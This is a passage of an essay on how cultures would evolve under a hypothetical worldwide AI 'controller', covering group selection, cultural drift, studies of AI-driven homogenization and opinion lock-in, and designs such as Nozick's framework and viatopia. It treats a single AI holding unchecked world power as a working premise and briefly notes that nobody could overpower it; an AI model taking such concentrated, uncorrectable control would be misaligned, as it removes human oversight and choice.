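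People also repair their own institutions. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing town of Alanya was running out of fish. After about ten years of trial and error, the fishers agreed to divide the water into numbered spots, draw lots for them, and move along one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the good spots, and cheats were easy to catch. The town hadn't lost to a rival or copied a more successful neighbour. Smith thinks selection between groups is too slow to explain such cases.

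Other critics question the measurements. Selection between groups is strong only if the groups differ. Researchers measure this difference with *F*, the share of all variation that lies between groups. A practice that harms individuals can spread if its benefit to the group, divided by its harm to the individual, exceeds (1 − *F*)/*F*. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that *F* between neighbouring countries was about 8% for cultural values and 0.5% for genes. By these estimates, the benefit would have to be about 12 times the harm for a cultural practice and 199 times for a genetic trait. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson object that values often change gradually from place to place, so researchers may be dividing a continuous range into separate groups.

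If *F* fell from 8% to 4%, the benefit would have to be 24 times the cost. A controller that encouraged everyone to mix could therefore weaken this kind of selection considerably without banning anything.

If the critics are right, cultures can improve themselves in peacetime, which is good news for a controller. But Smith explains that, under the version of the theory Turchin favours, some institutions may survive only because they help a group compete. These would probably become simpler and use fewer resources if the competition stopped. Few people would miss the armies, but a system of mutual aid that neighbours had kept up partly out of fear of a common enemy would be a greater loss.

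### Two centuries of peace in Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns comes fairly close to a test of competition without war. These military rulers took power in 1603, put down the last large revolt in 1638, and then kept the country almost free of war for more than 200 years. Some 260 regional lords governed their own domains but could not fight each other. The shoguns also banned Christianity, made households register with a Buddhist temple, and forbade nearly all Japanese to travel abroad.

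The arts changed constantly in Tokugawa Japan, where theatres, publishers and cooks had many rivals and competed without war. Kabuki theatre began in 1603 with a woman called Okuni and her troupe. The government banned women from the stage in 1629, so men took over the female roles and developed their own style. Printers began to make full-colour woodblock prints in the 1760s, and cooks in Edo, now Tokyo, were selling hand-pressed sushi by the 1820s. After a shogun relaxed the ban on foreign books in 1720, a few doctors taught themselves Dutch to read about anatomy. In 1830 more than four million people, out of about 30 million, suddenly set off on pilgrimage to Ise.

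Even the warriors' culture changed. *Hagakure*, one of the most famous books on how a samurai should live and die, records the sayings of a man who never fought in battle.

Politics changed far less. The same family ruled through much the same system of domains and hereditary ranks until American warships arrived in 1853. The regime had fallen by 1868, and in 1871 the new government abolished the domains. This fits the idea that political institutions need outside rivals to force them to change, and a worldwide controller would have no such rivals. But the shoguns had prevented most foreign contact as well as war, so it's hard to tell whether peace or isolation kept politics so stable.

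The shoguns also suppressed some cultures as part of keeping the peace. They saw Christianity as a threat to their rule, and Japanese Christians had to practise in secret for more than two centuries. Tokugawa Japan is good evidence that a long peace can be full of cultural change, but not that rulers will tolerate every kind.

### Hanson's worry about drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that peace and prosperity have already damaged cultural evolution. He compares cultures to species. On his account, cultures stay healthy if there is enough variety among them and selection removes failing ones. They get into trouble if their environment changes faster than selection can respond, or if their members keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with what works. He calls this last process and the resulting decay cultural drift.

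Hanson thinks all four conditions have worsened over the past few centuries. Trade, travel and mass media have merged thousands of peasant cultures into a few large ones. Wars, famines and plagues now destroy fewer societies. Technology transforms daily life within a generation, and people admire activists who overturn old norms. He worries less about the cultures of business firms, since there are many firms and bad ones often go bankrupt.

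In a simple model, a norm such as the usual age of marriage starts some distance from whatever would serve the society best. Each generation, selection closes 10% of the gap, and the norm then moves about one point in a random direction. The gap will typically be about 2.3 points, however long the society lasts. Without selection, it would typically be 10 points after 100 generations and 100 points after 10,000.

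A changing environment makes this worse. If the best value moves steadily by half a point each generation, the norm will trail it by about 5 points on average. If there is less variety to select from, and selection closes only 5% of the gap each generation, the norm will trail by 10 points.

Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. About 2.1 children per woman would keep the population steady. If women average 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and ten billion people would become about 170 million after ten generations. Hanson expects small, inward-looking groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace the shrinking cultures. The Amish number about 400,000 and are growing about as fast as the Hutterites. At that rate, there would be more than 400 million Amish in two centuries.

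Hanson connects this to government in *Dangers of Competent Governance*. Past governments were bad at running most things, so they left much of life to competition. He suggests that this weakness may have been a big reason cultures evolved so much. A more competent government could do without the competition, and its culture might then drift further into trouble.

This is awkward for Hanson, who invented futarchy, a form of government that he hopes will be very competent. People vote on what they want, and betting markets decide which policies would achieve it. He can't think of a more promising way to stop cultural drift, but he admits that most societies might use futarchy for something else.

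*Beware Competent World Govt* describes the result he fears most. A world government that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at both. It would prevent rivals from arising while drift shrank humanity "comfortably toward extinction", without anyone having to suffer or even complain. A controller that judged its success by peace and popularity would be in much the same position, and would score very well on both measures even as humanity declined.

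Hanson is more hopeful about a world with several competent governments. Some would choose bad goals and decline quickly, while others would choose good ones and flourish, so competition would favor good goals in the long run. A single controller would have no competitors, so it would have to choose the right goal the first time or have some way to notice and correct its mistake.

### What his critics can say

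By "adaptive", Hanson means roughly that a culture helps its people survive and multiply, as in biology. A culture can be adaptive in this sense without being good. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, makes a related point about the rise of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over it, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. But early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen this change if they had somehow been able to choose.

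Conquest also destroyed cultures with no obvious faults. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had lived for centuries under a law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived by ship. The Moriori held a council and decided to keep their law, and the newcomers killed or enslaved them. Within 30 years, violence, slavery and disease had reduced the Moriori from about 1,700 people to about 100. Their law was maladaptive after the Māori arrived, but that hardly shows it was a bad law.

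Hanson could accept both points, because his argument depends only on the claim that a culture which can't sustain itself will eventually lose whatever was good about it, not on the claim that selection makes cultures good. That seems right, and it is the part of his argument that a controller should take most seriously.

People can correct a failing culture without waiting for it to lose to another one, as the fishers of Alanya did. But the fishers could see that the fish were disappearing, and they wanted them back. Low birth rates are harder to correct because each couple may be happy with its own choice. A controller could at least measure slow changes like this and tell people about them, but it is much less certain that people would act.

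It's also unclear how much of today's cultural change is harmful drift. Birth rates, for example, have fallen partly because women have more education and fewer children die. Some of these changes are improvements that most people would refuse to give up, even if they make a society less adaptive.

### Choosing the future instead

Hanson fears a world without enough competition, while Assadi asks whether competition will leave people any choice. An *evolutionary future* is one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi describes three things that might prevent it: a world government, very strong cooperation between separate powers, or weapons and geography that favour defence so heavily that people can ignore their competitors.

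If no world government forms, cooperation fails and defence doesn't have the advantage, Assadi thinks it is difficult to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided. Someone who agrees might see a 60% chance that no world government will form, a 70% chance that cooperation will fail in that case, and a 50% chance that defence won't have the advantage if both fail. For them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first.

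A controller would be a world government in Assadi's sense. It would prevent invasions, giving every culture the protection that the ocean gave the Moriori before ships could reach them. People could keep a law against killing, work three days a week or spend a third of their income on temples without worrying that a harsher neighbour would overrun them. This is the best argument that peace would free cultures to develop, since many ways of life may have disappeared, or never been tried, because they made societies weak in war.

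But Assadi says only that a world government would let *leaders* choose. A small people whose future depends on the controller's choices hasn't chosen that future any more than the hunter-gatherers did. Assadi also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a worldwide dictatorship might stagnate because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. A controller would need a firm reason not to adopt the easier rule.

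Assadi notes that a future people have chosen can still include competition, such as businesses competing for customers or politicians for votes, as long as somebody set up the competition on purpose. A controller could let cultures compete for members and imitators while banning armies, much as a government lets companies compete but stops them from burning down each other's factories.

### May a controller let a culture die?

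Even without war, some cultures will shrink and a few will disappear if people are free to copy their neighbours, move away and decide how many children to have. A controller that had guaranteed every culture's survival couldn't let any disappear. Its guarantee would then do more to stop cultural evolution than its ban on war, which removes only conquest and still lets cultures compete through imitation, migration and birth rates.

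New cultures can make up for these losses if enough of them form. Suppose there are 10,000 cultures and 1% of them disappear in each generation. If 100 new ones form per generation, the total stays at 10,000. If only 20 form, the total falls gradually towards 2,000, where a 1% loss equals the 20 new cultures. A controller meant to preserve variety should therefore give the formation of new cultures at least as much weight as the survival of old ones.

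A culture's death may be unfair even without violence, because past wrongs continue to have effects in peacetime, as the mission's ban on Lardil initiation did. English has so many speakers partly because of the British Empire. A controller would have to account for such effects before accepting a culture's disappearance as the result of free choice.

The Shakers, a Christian sect that settled in America in 1774, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. They declined without being conquered, because they don't marry or have children, so they depend on converts, and few people want to join. Their plain furniture has remained popular, and people who have never met a Shaker still copy it. To guarantee that the Shakers survived, a controller would have to find them recruits or persuade them to give up celibacy, which they have chosen to keep for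 two and a half centuries.

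## How an AI that forbids nothing still shapes culture

A controller could avoid both the protection route and the stability route by not guaranteeing any culture's survival and by letting every community argue, split and shrink. It would probably still teach children, translate between languages, give advice about illness and marriage, and help people write letters and sermons. Traditions could then fossilize by a third route, the influence route, because billions of people would take their words and ideas from one source.

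Suppose each family in a village has its own version of a wedding song. A young couple asks the controller for the words, and it gives them the version that appears most often in its records. Their friends do the same the next year. Nobody has banned the other versions, and the couple could have asked an aunt. But after a generation the whole village may be singing whichever version somebody happened to write down before the controller took power.

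The controller could instead compose a beautiful new song for every couple. The songs would then change constantly, but the villagers would have stopped writing them. Their tradition would still formally pass the first test of a living one, because they would have the right to revise it, but they would no longer use that right.

Schools, printing and television also spread standard versions of things, and people kept inventing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI is different because it is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in all its roles in cultural evolution. That could weaken the feedback that has kept culture roughly in line with human interests.

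### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) provides the usual framework for studying how AI shapes culture. It defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argues that machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution. Image generators add variation, chatbots transmit knowledge, and recommendation systems affect selection by determining what people see.

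An AI's influence on a culture can be healthy. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played one move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. The quality of professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose soon after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and developed new ones that neither people nor AlphaGo had played.

The same controller could write a song, teach it to children and recommend it to their parents, so a slight preference for one kind of melody would influence what it writes, what it teaches and what it recommends.

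### What researchers have measured

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, point out that people often confuse novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far one work departs from earlier ones, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from each other. AI can raise novelty while lowering diversity. In one study they review, people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Every unassisted idea was unique, but 94% of the ideas people had with ChatGPT's help had overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

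Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how this depends on the number of people using the AI. They collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, such as explanations for why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested aliens, a huge cloud, and an artist erasing an illusion. The AI suggested a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

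They measured diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of people use the AI, diversity is

(1 − *x*)²*D*ₕ + *x*²*D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*ₕₐ,

where *D*ₕ is the average difference between two unaided works, *D*ₐ between two AI-assisted works, and *D*ₕₐ between one of each. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, diversity rises from 0.5 to 0.525 when a quarter of people use the AI. It is back at 0.5 when half do, and falls to 0.3 when everyone does. The first users add variety because their work is unlike everybody else's, and the last ones remove it. A controller that everyone consulted would be at the bad end of this curve.

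In the experiment, the AI generally improved quality but reduced diversity as more people used it. How they used it mattered a lot. When the AI supplied only ideas and people did the writing, their hypotheses were more varied than unaided ones, though their stories were slightly less varied. Using five models and a range of personas also helped in most cases. But Nguyen and colleagues simulated the spread of AI by mixing samples of work rather than observing a real population adopt it.

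Several studies have looked for narrowing across cultures. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that chatbots overuse words for the same few concepts, such as "emphasize" and "innovative", in very different languages. After ChatGPT's release, these words became more common in news writing in most of the 34 languages, while comparable words did not. This is only a correlation, but journalists in so many countries are unlikely to have independently started favoring words for the same concepts at the same time.

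*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. These traces have weakened since chatbots arrived, and they weakened further in an experiment where a model rewrote the abstracts. Few authors have everything rewritten, so the experiment gives an upper limit on the effect. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes an earlier study in which autocomplete suggestions led Indian participants to adopt American writing patterns. Some of these changes do little harm. A Finnish chemist may be glad that her English no longer sounds Finnish, though the loss would matter more in a letter to her grandmother.

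Similar wording also doesn't have to mean similar ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online coding competitions. Many of the programs set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random choices repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from a comic novel. Burtch estimates that about 42% of programs with a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out. By May 2026 the share was 91.9%. Variable names and other routine details also became more alike, but the methods contestants used to solve the problems stayed as varied as before.

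Burtch thinks this happens because people leave to the AI whatever they don't much care about. They choose the method themselves and let the AI pick the seed. The competitions also reward originality, so the result may not hold where it isn't rewarded. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) likewise links differences in diversity to how much AI text people adopted under different incentives.

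The pattern can reverse when no people are involved. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), language models wrote at length and kept using new words, but the range of their meanings soon stopped growing. Human writing on the same topics was more varied. Giving the models detailed personas didn't reliably help.

Networks that mix people and AI agents can produce more varied stories than networks of either alone. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) gave networks of people, AI agents or both a story about a man, John, whose cat was playing with his lost key. Participants chose a neighbour's version, rewrote it and passed it on, for 25 rounds. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but gradually converged on themes such as the cosmos. People kept John, the cat and the key in their stories.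 The mixed networks started with little variety and ended with the most, apparently because the AI agents added new material while the people kept the stories connected to earlier versions.

People can also keep a machine's discovery after the machine is gone. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) describes an experiment with a game in which the best strategy required small losses early on. Only one of 600 people in the human-only groups found it. Other groups began with some AI agents that had already learned it, and in nine of these 15 groups the strategy lasted throughout the experiment. The game had a score, so everybody could see that the strategy worked.

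Human taste can narrow a culture too. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study of 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a website where people remix AI-generated pictures. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, even though the novel ones led to more popular remixes. All these results depend on how researchers measure similarity, and one common method, embedding cosine, may partly measure text length instead, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) suggests.

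### When a machine repeats people's opinions back to them

These experiments are short, so researchers use simulations to study what might happen over many years. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a feedback loop in which a model learns opinions from its users and then repeats them back. For example, villagers might lean slightly towards thinking an old burial rite is unlucky. They tell the controller, which reports that opinion is against the rite. Each villager takes this as independent confirmation, becomes more confident, and tells the controller so. The villagers have then counted the same weak evidence twice, and they count it again each time the loop repeats.

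In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to miss the truth, however much evidence it collects. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

How alarming this is for a controller with billions of users depends a lot on λ₁. If the controller takes a plain average, the weights it gives people add up to 1, so (*N* − 1)λ₁ = 1. The group then goes wrong only if λ₂ is above 1, meaning that people trust the machine more than themselves. Such trust would often be foolish with a present chatbot, but it might seem sensible after a controller had kept the peace for a century.

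Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people debating topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an expert who summarized everyone's views and reported them back. Opinions on all four topics clustered near one extreme. But the simulated people could consult only the expert, and the convergence may partly result from how language models behave. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, found a persistent tendency towards uniform values in groups of models playing people from different cultures, and discussion strengthened that tendency.

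Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations that people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trends mostly turned downwards when a new version of a model arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

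This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops happened, and what people type into a chatbot isn't a full record of what they believe.

### Helpers, ghostwriters and borders

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to skills when people use AI. It distinguishes AI used as a *complement*, which gives suggestions while the person does the work, from AI used as a *substitute*, which does most of the work. The paper builds on Henrich's model of Tasmania, where α is the typical loss of skill when learners copy the best teacher and β is how much their copies vary.

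AI makes learners more accurate but also more alike. In one comparison, Zhong and colleagues assume that a complement cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while a substitute halves both. Here is what Henrich's formula gives for 5,000 people with α = 8 and β = 1:

| | Average learner's shortfall from the best teacher | Rise in the group's average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Complement | 5.9 | 2.2 |
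| Substitute | 3.7 | 0.5 |

Each person does best with an AI substitute, but the group then improves half as fast as it would with no AI, because exceptional learners become rarer. In Zhong and colleagues' own simulation, groups using an AI substitute led at first, but groups using an AI complement overtook them after 18 generations.

If everyone mixes freely and copies whoever is doing better, people switch to using AI as a substitute before the long-term harm appears. Strong boundaries between groups can prevent this through cultural group selection, because a group that uses AI as a complement has time to do better than the others, which then copy it. In one set of simulations, this worked only when about nine in ten of the encounters in which people picked up AI habits were within their own group. Zhong and colleagues admit that their model lacks strong empirical support. Like the earlier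 models of invention, it also applies only to things people can score.

Separate groups might also use separate AIs. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Culture*, Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues (2024) simulated this by comparing arrangements such as national and global AI. Less globalised AI helped promote diversity in the short run but risked eliminating it in the long run. The risk grew when people and AI were less grounded in each other's beliefs. This is compatible with the work of Zhong and colleagues, in which boundaries slow the spread of habits among people, but it means that giving every nation its own AI doesn't guarantee lasting diversity. A controller that relied on early results could think the policy was working until it was too late to prevent the loss.

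### Niches of one

Other writers expect AI to fragment culture. Quillette's *AI and the End of Common Culture* argues that expensive production creates shared culture, because a costly film needs an audience of millions, while cheaper production lets creators serve smaller groups. In 1983, 106 million people watched the last episode of the American comedy *M\*A\*S\*H*, while the top-rated finale of 2019 drew 18 million. The essay predicts "cultural niches of one" if AI makes creation free, because a song would then need to please only one listener.

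Audiences have fragmented, though most of that happened before generative AI. But a niche of one is barely a culture, since culture has to pass from one person to another. Fragmentation also doesn't rule out homogenization. A million people could each have a song that nobody else has heard, and all the songs could sound much the same.

According to Youngblood and colleagues, AI-assisted books grew from almost none of Amazon's new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025, and the number of releases roughly tripled. Average quality fell, but readers had more fairly good books to choose from, which raised the estimated benefit to them by about 7%. However, plot elements recur far more often in AI-written stories than in human-written ones.

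In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) gives a more hopeful reason to tolerate some sameness: standard parts are easier to combine. If AI leads architects everywhere to use similar designs, an architect in Seoul can easily borrow a support system from a building in Berlin. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first, then recover through new combinations, but only if people select and rework what the AI gives them. Printing may have worked this way, by giving scholars identical texts to build on. This is still a theory, and nobody has measured the predicted recovery.

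### From chatbots to a controller

Nobody has tested an AI with a controller's power, so any conclusion about one is an inference. Its influence would be more worrying than that of present chatbots for two reasons. First, people can now choose between companies or not use AI at all, while a controller might run the schools, clinics and courts. Second, it would be much more capable. Burtch warns that people may let an AI choose even their basic approach if they think it knows better, and a controller often would know better.

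On the other hand, a controller could understand its own influence far better than a chatbot company understands its chatbot's, and it wouldn't need to sell anything. Some of the narrowing in today's systems may come from faults that a better designer could fix.

### Correcting the influence without choosing the result

If the controller noticed that its help was making the world's wedding songs more alike, it could set a target level of diversity and steer back to it. Nguyen and colleagues describe reaching a "desired collective diversity" by redesigning the AI or by controlling how many people use it. That is reasonable for a brainstorming tool, but applying it to a whole civilisation requires somebody to decide how much diversity is desirable.

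Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity means something only relative to a context, so the people concerned must say which differences matter. If ten villages have ten languages and one religion, a linguist would call them diverse, but a missionary might not. A diversity target can also conflict with what people want. If two valleys' songs converge because people come to like each other's music, a controller below its target would have to make the songs differ again.

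The controller could try to restore whatever diversity would have existed without its influence. This goal is seemingly neutral, but a worldwide controller has no unaffected world to use for comparison. It could leave some communities without its help as a control group, but sick people there would suffer. It could simulate such communities instead, but work by Xu and colleagues suggests that the simulations may be too uniform.

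Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that the better AI becomes at describing a culture, the worse it may become at forecasting it, because the same systems are now changing the culture. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The comparison is loose, but the practical difficulty is real. If a controller predicted that a dance would decline and told the dancers, telling them would change the outcome.

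The most promising option is for the controller to limit its influence and accept whatever diversity results, so it needs no target for how different cultures should be. It could keep track of which opinions it had helped to form, so that it didn't present them as fresh evidence. When someone asked for a wedding song, it could mention the aunt, or suggest a few ideas before offering a draft. Communities could choose among AI systems, or decide that the controller may translate their hymns but not compose them.

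Even if an AI forbids nothing, someone must decide how much help it gives, and that decision affects culture. Zhong and colleagues' model suggests that leaving the decision to individuals may not work, because each person gains by asking the AI for a finished song. A community could agree on a limit, as speakers of a small language might vote for a school law, and change it later.

Limits like this are easier to accept for songs than for medicine. A midwife who asks how to stop a haemorrhage should get a complete answer at once, not three hints and a suggestion to ask a relative. But in many communities the midwife also says the prayers and names the child, and people who have come to trust the controller's medical advice will probably ask it about the prayers too.

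## Designs that fix the rules and leave cultures open

A controller that lets communities limit its help must still decide what to enforce everywhere. One proposal is a *fixed frame*, a small set of permanent rules within which cultures develop as they like. The rules might ban armies and guarantee everyone the right to leave their community, but not regulate religion, language or marriage.

Fixing the rules and leaving cultures open is a good reply to both the protection route and the stability route. The controller guarantees the rules rather than the survival of any culture, so it never has to hold people to a description of their own way of life. It acts against violence but not against change, so a congregation can split without asking permission.

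### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it. The people in it have the same power, so anyone who can think of a better world can leave for it. If you imagine a world full of servants, they will soon leave. A world lasts only if none of its members can think of another lasting world that they would prefer.

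Real people can found and leave communities, though they can't create worlds. Nozick lists more than thirty people, including Socrates, Picasso and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and does not believe that one kind of society would be best for them all. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people may try any community that others will join. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and enforces each person's right to leave. A community can be as strict as its members wish. It may restrict books or require members to share everything equally, though the central authority may do neither.

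Nozick also thinks nobody knows enough to design the best society from scratch. In his framework, people abandon or repair communities that work badly and copy those that work well. Unlike natural selection, this process can easily bring back a failed idea, because people keep records and may find that the idea suits new conditions. An AI controller with good archives could help people revive such ideas.

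Nozick admits that his framework has gaps. Leaving is hard for people who have put down roots in a community that then changes, so he suggests that when they join, they insist on a contract promising compensation. Children need to learn about other ways of life, even if their parents object. He also says he has nothing special to add about how to control an authority strong enough to enforce the framework. The large literature on checks and balances for human governments is much less helpful for an authority that nobody can overpower.

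Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that a community may keep its members only because they would lose too much by leaving. Suppose a woman would gain 5 units of benefit from living in the next valley but lose 20 by giving up her house, her friends and daily visits to her mother. She stays, and an observer who counts departures would think she was content.

Bader explains that in Nozick's framework, different communities matter only because people want different things. If everyone wanted the same life, a single kind of community would be best. A controller that adopted the framework could therefore not promise to keep the number of cultures from falling.

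### Archipelago and Hanson's walls

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a group of uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, radical libertarians another, and dieters a third where nobody may leave open boxes of donuts lying around. A central government called UniGov has a short list of jobs:

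- It prevents wars, using an army that every community helps to fund.
- It stops harms that cross borders, such as pollution.
- It lets each community decide how much outside media to admit.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who wants to leave.
- It teaches every child about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It provides ships for groups that want to settle empty land.

People can therefore found new societies, which Tegmark's benevolent dictator did not provide for. But UniGov does more than the list suggests, since it also enforces strict laws on raising children and taxes people who use one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. Its class for children must include "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and devout parents may disagree with UniGov about what that is.

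Alexander doubts that many people would use their right to leave. Americans can move fairly easily between fifty states with different laws, but few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and families. He concludes that the Archipelago is a useful ideal to compare the real world with, not a practical plan, and that people could get closer to it by forming subcultures, many of them online.

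Robin Hanson, who worries about cultural drift, also considers how different societies could share a world. In his Overcoming Bias post *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), he imagines a human quarter in a city full of strange aliens. The *garden* is life inside the quarter, the *world* is the politics of the whole city, and the *wall* is the arrangements through which humans deal with aliens. Hanson thinks outsiders can say little in general about gardens, because they depend on details that only residents understand. But very different utopias could use similar walls. For example, a village could agree to pay a foreign doctor only if the patient recovers, without sharing the doctor's values or understanding the treatment.

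This design would suit a controller meant to stay out of people's private affairs, since it could enforce standard contracts at each community's borders and ignore what happens inside. It works less well when someone inside wants something from outside, such as a sixteen-year-old who wants to watch a forbidden film.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for a "viatopia" instead of a final destination. A viatopia is a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career. He would keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

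A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify.

MacAskill's definition of viatopia doesn't mention cultural variety. He wants to keep options open mainly because people in every generation have been confident that they knew what the perfect society was, and they have been wrong. He counts Nozick's framework and the Archipelago as possible viatopias, along with his own idea of a world in which people's free choices let the best societies win out. If the best societies did win out, many others would presumably shrink or disappear.

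In the comments, Wei Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and David Mathers notes that MacAskill doesn't mention concentrated power. This omission matters a great deal here because a controller concentrates power more than any government ever has. MacAskill's wishes for stability and open futures could also conflict if people come to want a future without the structures he would protect.

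### Ramsahoye's four outcomes

These designs all depend on how much passes between communities, which is the subject of the most systematic recent attempt to map the possibilities. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, describes a world of many societies with two variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a society keeps its character as children grow up and newcomers arrive. *Permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its boundaries. High and low values of each give four outcomes:

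| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | *Enclosure*: cultures stay distinct, but people and ideas are stuck inside them | *Uplift*: cultures stay distinct while people and ideas move between them |
| **Low integrity** | *Collapse*: cultures lose their character and nothing from outside can revive them | *Monocultural takeover*: one culture spreads everywhere |

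Ramsahoye wants uplift and regards the other three as disasters. A takeover could happen because a very contagious set of ideas spreads without anyone planning it, or because one country wins a race to build AI and imposes its culture. It could even happen because everyone adopts the same attractive vision of a good society, which Ramsahoye also counts as a failure because the world would lose other good ways of living.

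Enclosure could happen if AI systems screened everything that crossed a border, or if governments shaped their citizens to never want to leave. Collapse would resemble a worldwide dark age, which in the worst case would last for millions of years because no healthy culture could reach the others. A society might also recover, or recover and collapse repeatedly. Ramsahoye places a "clash of civilisations", in which cultures compete for survival and power, between the four extremes.

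Ramsahoye's typology is useful, but it measures integrity partly by how well a society resists change. Quebec would have scored badly on this during its Quiet Revolution, even though Quebeckers themselves were making the changes. A better measure would be whether a society's members control the changes.

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, describes what he calls the *symmetry problem*. A community can defend itself against takeover by closing its borders and filtering information, but these measures also trap its members, silence its dissenters and keep out ideas it could have learned from. If the community drops these measures, it is exposed to takeover again. Aggarwal thinks the solution, if there is one, is selective defences that stop manipulation and let everything else through.

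That would require a very accurate filter. Suppose 1,000 messages reach a valley each day and 10 of them are manipulative. A filter that catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly blocks 10% of the others will stop 9 manipulative messages and 99 harmless ones, so 11 out of every 12 messages it blocks are harmless. An AI controller could probably build a better filter, but it would still need to decide whether a preacher who terrifies people with descriptions of hell is manipulating them or sincerely warning them.

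Ramsahoye also worries about a world with no takeover and no prisons, where many decent societies coexist forever. He calls this *perpetual pluralism* and considers it a lesser moral catastrophe, because nothing would select the better societies and the world would never make moral progress. This is a fair warning for a controller designed to preserve every listed culture. But societies can learn without becoming alike or dying out, as when one village copies its neighbour's rule on drinking and keeps its own religion. Someone would also have to judge which societies are "the most morally advanced", and a controller that removed the others could easily be wrong.

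Much of the design is still missing. Ramsahoye calls the middle way between a government that does too little and one that does too much "autopoetic alignment", meaning continuous self-correction. He acknowledges that he leaves it underspecified. He suggests a parliament in which AI systems represent the world's cultures. But each system would need a model of its culture, and unless the culture's members could correct that model, the parliament would be another way of holding them to an old description.

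### A missionary faith

Suppose a friendly religion starts with 1% of the world's people and wins converts only by persuasion. If the ratio of believers to everyone else grows by 3% a year, the religion will reach 99% of humanity after about 310 years. It will win over less than 1% of the world's population in any year, so no single year will look like an emergency.

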